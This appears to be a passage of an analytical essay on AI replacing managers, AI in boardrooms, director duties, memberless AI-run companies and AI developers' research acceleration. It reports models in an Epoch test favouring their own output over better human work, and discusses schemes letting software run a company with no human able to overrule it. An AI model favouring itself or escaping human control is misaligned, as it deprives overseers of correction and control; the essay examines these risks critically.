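Meta, which owns Facebook, has been cutting managers for longer. In 2023, it told many managers to take jobs that didn't involve managing people or leave. In May 2026, it cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, and managers lost a disproportionate share of them. But in September, it asked some employees in its new Applied AI division whether they would like to lead teams again, according to Tronco (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks*.

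The division trains AI models and helps put them into Meta's products. About 7,000 employees had moved there, including former managers. Munis notes in *Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha think AI can make middle management obsolete* (2026) that an AI team at Meta had 50 employees for every manager in the spring. A manager who talked to each of those 50 people for half an hour a week would spend 25 hours on the conversations. Removing so many layers cuts a company's posts by only about a tenth, so a little confusion could cancel out the gain.

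But the reversal is small. The offer was voluntary and covered one division, and Business Insider's report of it relies on four unnamed people. A new division with thousands of people brought in from elsewhere might need extra managers for its first year, even if AI could do their work later. It is also unclear whether Meta had given the missing managers' work to AI, as Block says it intends to. The 2023 cuts came before companies could buy capable AI agents, so Meta evidently had other reasons for wanting fewer managers.

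Meta may have used AI for one management task, choosing whom to dismiss. In July, 26 employees sued the company, alleging that it had used internal AI systems and activity data in a way that singled out people on medical, parental or family leave for the May cuts. No court has established whether that happened. If software did count time on leave as low activity, it would have produced an unfair decision from accurate monitoring.

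### Why these cases prove so little

Dorsey admits that Block hired too many people, and partly blames having built separate organisations for Square and Cash App, a structure he says he corrected in 2024. He also thinks over-hiring is only part of the explanation. The company had 13,000 employees in late 2023, and it cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and another 931 in March 2025. A company with more staff than it needs can dismiss the excess when it buys an AI system, and its costs will fall even if it never uses the system.

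Companies also have a reason to attribute layoffs to AI. Saying that AI has made staff twice as productive promises investors growth, and it is less embarrassing than admitting that the company hired too many people. Block's shares had been lagging for some time, but they jumped by almost 20% after the February announcement. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) dates the company's restructuring to 2024. The AI explanation may still be true, but Dorsey would have had good reason to give it even if it weren't.

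Above all, nobody knows how Block would have done if it had kept its managers. It could have tested this by giving its world model to a randomly chosen half of its teams and leaving the rest with their managers for six months. Instead, it changed the whole company at once, in the same year that its lending boomed, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate.

Other companies' cuts have similar problems. *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026) reports that in a survey of 15,000 professionals by the consultancy Korn Ferry, 41% said their employer had cut management layers in the previous year. The internet company Cloudflare cut about a fifth of its staff, and its chief executive said most of them were "measurers", such as middle managers, auditors and finance staff. But Cloudflare also had a record number of vacancies, which suggests it was partly replacing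 one kind of employee with another. Amazon said it cut 14,000 office jobs to reduce bureaucracy.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) cites research by Babina and colleagues (2025), who used CVs and job advertisements to show that firms adopting AI ended up with more junior workers and fewer middle managers. Because it compares many companies, this research is better evidence than any single layoff that AI and flatter companies go together. The finding contrasts with the slight rise in the share of managerial and senior jobs among American startups, which had few managers to cut.

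### AI systems with executive titles

A few organisations have given AI systems board or chief executive roles. In 2014, the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures announced that an algorithm called VITAL had joined its board. VITAL analysed biotechnology companies, and the firm treated it as an observer because the law didn't recognise it as a director. In 2022, the Chinese games company NetDragon made an AI character, Tang Yu, the rotating chief executive of a subsidiary. The rum company Dictador gave a similar title to a humanoid robot called Mika, but people still made the company's major decisions. In 2025, Kazakhstan's state investment fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced that its AI system, SKAI, would have a vote on its board.

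An AI's title is a poor guide to how much it decides. None of these organisations seems to have published a case in which the AI overruled the people around it, and even a real vote changes the outcome only when the other directors are almost evenly split. Luna, the agent in charge of Andon Labs' shop, has no board seat, but both it and Skyfall AI's Steve-001 decide far more than Mika appears to have done.

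### What directors have to do themselves

Block, like many large American companies, is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware's General Corporation Law requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human. Block therefore couldn't replace its board with AI. The United Kingdom's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one human director. Other companies have sometimes filled the remaining seats on British boards, but software can't because it is not a person in law.

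Delaware has no equally explicit rule for chief executives. A company could call its AI the chief executive and let it make most daily decisions, but legally the system would be a tool. It couldn't owe anyone a duty, and shareholders couldn't sue it. The directors would still be responsible for having put it in charge.

Delaware law lets other people run a company's business under the board's direction, and directors may rely in good faith on experts. But the directors themselves must approve a merger before shareholders vote on it. Delaware's courts have also held since 1996 that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for reporting serious problems, and must not ignore its warnings. British directors must exercise independent judgment and reasonable care. In a case that followed the collapse of Barings Bank, the English High Court held that directors who delegate a task must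 still supervise it.

The board of a bakery chain could let AI set every price and roster. If the AI recommended selling the company, the directors would have to consider the offer and vote on it. If customers started falling ill, the directors couldn't defend themselves by saying the AI had detected no problem.

These rules require a person to hold the post but can't ensure that the person thinks decisions through. A director who approves every recommendation within a minute has probably broken the duty of independent judgment, but that would be hard to prove in court if the recommendations were usually good. Human boards in the 2041 scenario leave much of their work to AI in roughly this way.

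Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (November 2026) that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and think that in many cases it should. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Meta's Alexandr Wang argued for keeping people in charge.

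### When the chief executive asks AI instead of the board

A human board can supervise a company only if it knows what is going on, and it learns much of this from the chief executive. In Ferreira and Li's model, AI makes chief executives less willing to share information with the board.

In the model, a chief executive finds a possible deal but may not know how to assess it. The board can help, but it also decides whether to dismiss the chief executive, and asking for help suggests lower ability. Before AI, a chief executive who has asked for help has a one-in-three chance of solving the next problem alone, compared with one in two for a newcomer, so a tough board would bring in the newcomer. Knowing this, the chief executive may keep quiet and let the deal fail. Shareholders do best with a fairly friendly board, even though it sometimes keeps a chief executive it would be better to replace.

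AI offers a way to get help in private. For an AI that solves problems by itself, the model's assumptions imply that a struggling chief executive will go to the board only if

π ≤ (1 − η − κ) × w / B

Here, π is the chance that the board is tough, 1 − η is the expected result with the board's help, κ is the chance that the AI solves the problem, w is the bonus for success, and B is the value to the chief executive of keeping the job. Suppose the board's help succeeds 80% of the time and the bonus is worth as much as the job. Without AI, the chief executive will ask the board for help as long as the chance that it is tough is at most 80%. With an AI that is right half the time, that limit falls to 30%. Above 30%, the chief executive uses the AI's answer, although the board's would have been much better.

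Shareholders respond by choosing a friendlier board. This makes the chief executive's job safer, so shareholders can pay less for it. The chief executive ends up no better off, and the company is worth less. An AI that improves the chief executive's skill also leads to weaker monitoring and lower pay, but it makes the company more valuable. Giving the directors AI too helps somewhat, but it would reverse the effect only if it improved their abilities much more than the chief executive's.

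Ferreira and Li don't test this theory on real boards, and it assumes that the chief executive's use of AI is private. A company could record the chief executive's conversations with AI and let directors read them, though the chief executive might then use a personal account. If Block's directors could question its company world model themselves, they would depend less on what Dorsey chose to tell them, but they would still have to trust whoever controlled the model.

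### Companies without members

The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that American law on limited liability companies, a more flexible form than the corporation, could in effect give an AI legal standing. Under his proposal, someone sets up such a company as its only member, which is roughly the equivalent of a shareholder. They sign an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a certain program decides, then withdraw. The company would still exist in law and could own property and sign contracts, but no person would be left to overrule the program.

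Many states' laws dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern argues that some of these laws let the operating agreement override that rule. Matthew Scherer, in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), disputes this reading and doubts that courts would accept a result that legislators never intended. Scherer's point seems strong, because a judge who dislikes the outcome could easily reason that an agreement between members makes little sense once there are none. A company without members would also need a bank, a computing provider and customers willing to deal with it, and any of them could insist on a responsible human.

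The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki takes the danger more seriously. According to Davis, LoPucki argues that a program in control of a company could use its rights to privacy, to a lawyer and to spend money on political campaigns. American states compete to attract companies, and companies can easily move between them, so LoPucki thinks it is almost impossible for any one government to prevent this.

Davis expects such "algorithmic corporations" because most of the parts already exist. The delivery company DoorDash has about 340 drivers for every employee, and software on such platforms already hires, pays and dismisses workers. On one American app, nurses bid against each other for hospital shifts, and the lowest bid wins. Ride-hailing companies can offer two drivers different pay for the same trip. An AI with enough data could work out the lowest wage each worker would accept and the highest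 price each customer would pay.

People run all the companies in these examples, so the harm that worries Davis doesn't require an algorithmic corporation. Knowing the lowest wage a nurse would accept is also much less useful to a hospital if another hospital offers more. His proposed remedies would work against both human-run and algorithmic companies. Governments could give more platform workers the rights of employees, limit charging different customers different prices, and require companies to disclose their owners and directors so that only people can hold those positions.

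## AI developers as a test of the idea

AI developers can use their AI to build better AI, and they get to use each new model before anyone else. So if any company is approaching a tech company singularity, it is probably an AI developer. These companies should be the first to show the signs, such as growth that rises with reinvestment, rivals that can't catch up, and leadership in unrelated industries within a year.

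The most detailed evidence on research speed comes from Anthropic, which let an independent evaluator study its internal data in 2026.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The evaluator was METR, a group that tests what AI systems can do. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in as much time as two and a half full-time employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about 15 people and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training, headcount and AI use. Anthropic let METR use its models for free but didn't pay it. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR couldn't freely examine Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

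METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
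| Other ways of analysing them | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. If Anthropic is now improving 1.9 times as fast as before, it would be improving only about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't cause the speed-up.

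Readers can't check the 80% figure. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. METR also disclosed that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised such redactions, and that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

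Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If it is right, it is keeping in-house knowledge that would help its rivals catch up, as Hanson's UberTool planned to do. But a company with ordinary trade secrets would do the same.

### Did AI cause the speed-up?

The public scores have another possible explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. These learn by reinforcement to work through a problem before they answer. Nobody credited AI agents with that speed-up, because agents weren't good enough yet. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up similarly in late 2025, so the same kind of training may have given Anthropic the same benefit a year later.

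METR partly agrees, since it thinks other factors contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It attributes most of the pace a year later to AI, but its reasons are redacted. Later data could help settle what caused the speed-up. If it was a training method, Anthropic should keep improving at about twice the old speed. If it was AI, better models should raise the speed to three or four times the old one, unless something else holds research back.

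Computing power for experiments might also deserve some of the credit. A company whose researchers have become more productive has a good reason to buy them more computers to test their ideas on. In a model that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses, the speed of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

If labour and computing power both double, progress is twice as fast. Doubling labour alone makes it only 1.46 times as fast, so AI's help with the labour would account for less than half of the speed-up. Arguably, Anthropic would have had less use for the extra computers without the AI, but someone still has to pay for them, so the research loop depends on the company's finances.

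Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, has estimated how much AI must be helping the researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she treats progress as the product of better software and more training compute. Suppose software normally provides two-thirds of the progress. To double the total while computing grows at its old rate, software has to improve 2.5 times as fast:

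2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2

If labour and experiments matter equally for software, researchers must be getting about six times as much done (2.5²). Cotra's own range is four to nine times, and she thinks ten times is plausible by now because the easier improvements are gone. Anthropic's staff informally report twelve times.

A tenfold gain in labour for only a twofold gain in speed suggests that computing power already limits Anthropic's research a good deal. Tom Davidson, an AI forecaster, is more hopeful. His *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that a doubling without a severe bottleneck refutes economists who expected experiments to hold research back almost at once. But he thinks a shortage of computing power could still hold it back later, and considers an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". According to Lorica, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further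 acceleration over the next year.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company meets when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, but it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

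### Google DeepMind's steadier pace

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of its own AI research in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) adds that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and DeepMind attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

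A month later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, as The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports. He used the term to mean AI helping people design, train and debug its successors.

Both statements could be true. Research gets harder as the easy improvements run out, so AI might be keeping DeepMind's progress from slowing without making it faster. A company can also release models more often without progressing faster, by dividing the same improvement into smaller steps. Still, the October report is a stronger reason to doubt an explosion than the interview is to expect one, because the report is based on measurements.

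### Work that AI leads, and work it can't yet judge

People also direct most of the research at Anthropic. For *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 research tasks from its July records. One Claude model examined how staff and AI did the tasks, and another rated how much of the work AI had done. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task meant doing most of it from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude did none of the measured work without human involvement.

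Claude was rating itself, so an outside check would be useful. But even if the true share is half as large, it has grown very fast.

AI has taken over more of the monitoring. One system at Anthropic checks what agents are about to do and can stop them. In August, it checked more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. Another reviews finished work, flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, and passes only the 50 or so most urgent to people. Human managers couldn't supervise work on this scale without software. The figures don't show how many harmful actions both systems miss.

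Choosing which projects to pursue is harder to automate, since it takes judgement that most benchmarks don't measure. Epoch AI therefore tested models on its employees' work and graded them by the standard it applies to staff. In October, it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two averaged 65% of the available marks.

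Epoch ran the test again in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met Epoch's standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's capabilities index. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

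In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also chose their own output over better work by people. That would be a serious fault in a manager who chooses between projects, because it would steer money towards the AI's own proposals.

The tasks come from one small research organisation. If the two rounds are comparable, 82% is a large improvement on October's best score, but an article that is 82% right may still need an editor who understands the subject. If so, AI could take over much of the work without managing it.

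AI also does poorly at inventing new research methods alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. People still have to supply many of the ideas, so writing more code helps less. This helps explain how Anthropic's engineers could be shipping eight times as much code as in earlier years, as Anthropic reports, while its models improve only about twice as fast.

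### Revenue and the price of computing

Anthropic's finances are a test of whether reinvested revenue is speeding up its growth. The company's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing described in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026).

That is twelvefold growth in a year. But in May, Todd (2026) put Anthropic's usual growth at about tenfold a year in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* So revenue grew only a little faster than usual in the year when, by METR's estimate, research sped up twofold.

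Growth also slowed within the year, from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. These rates imply revenue of roughly $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17 billion in the first three quarters, so Anthropic added less revenue in the third quarter ($5.4 billion) than in the second ($6.8 billion). At 47% a quarter, revenue would still grow nearly fivefold in a year, but in a company-level intelligence explosion the growth rate has to rise.

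The second quarter may have been exceptional, and one slower quarter doesn't rule out a later acceleration. The costs are more informative. Anthropic made a profit in the second quarter but an operating loss of $567 million in the third, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. It evidently needed more computers than it had arranged in advance and had to pay extra for them.

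Higher computing prices weaken the loop. In the earlier example, growth sped up only if the company could buy over 35% more computers with each doubling of capability, and revenue rose 42%. If computers also become 20% more expensive, the company can buy only 18% more of them with the same revenue, and growth slows.

Anthropic is trying to secure its supply for years ahead, and the filing lists about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, Anthropic would take in that much within two years, but the commitments would use up all of it. So the company is reinvesting far more than it earns today, and relies on investors and suppliers believing that its growth will continue. A company can do this whether or not its AI is improving the company.

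Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion a quarter is still equal to only about 0.06% of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion a year. The value Anthropic itself adds is smaller, since it buys so much computing from other firms.

### Selling to other industries

AI developers have mostly sold their technology to firms already in other industries, rather than trying to lead those industries themselves. The reader who compared two ways of going into mining expected this.

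In finance, Anthropic launched a version of Claude for banks, insurers and investment firms in July 2025. In law, OpenAI's start-up fund invested in Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms. In manufacturing, Google DeepMind partnered with the robot maker Apptronik in 2024.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, has come closer to a real entry into the drug industry. In 2021, it founded Isomorphic Labs to design medicines with AI. Isomorphic develops some of its own drugs, but in January 2024 it also agreed to design drugs for Eli Lilly and Novartis, for $82.5 million up front and possibly almost $3 billion later. Those two companies have experience in running trials and selling medicines that a newcomer would need years to build.

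Alphabet entered the taxi business itself, through Waymo. Waymo began working on self-driving cars in 2009 and opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Current AI might have shortened the research, but Waymo also needed test drives, vehicles and government permission.

SpaceX leads the market for rocket launches and also develops AI. It already led that market when it took over the AI developer xAI in 2026, so its lead is weak evidence of what its AI can do.

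AI developers may be able to enter more industries than they have, and Critch's definition is about ability. Selling to every bank may be more profitable than becoming one. But a developer short of computing power has to choose between using it for customers, research and new businesses, and so far developers have started few new businesses.

### How far behind the rivals are

Anthropic's faster research had not given it a clear lead by late 2026. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on Epoch's index, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon, which also tied (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). DeepMind had come close to the top while reporting no speed-up from AI. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic spent much of the year in which its research was faster catching up with OpenAI.

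Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Mantell and Stewart put the best of them six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. The gap may differ in other kinds of work, but a half-year lead is much too short for a company to take over an industry that needs new factories or years of trials.

But if the leading developers now improve twice as fast, a gap of six and a half months represents as much progress as 13 months used to.

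Developers also have stronger models that they haven't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still deny that progress had sped up, apart from one jump, but that the internal models make the speedup much harder to deny. A developer that had begun to advance faster than the others would have good reason to use its best model in-house first, so public rankings might not show its lead until months later.
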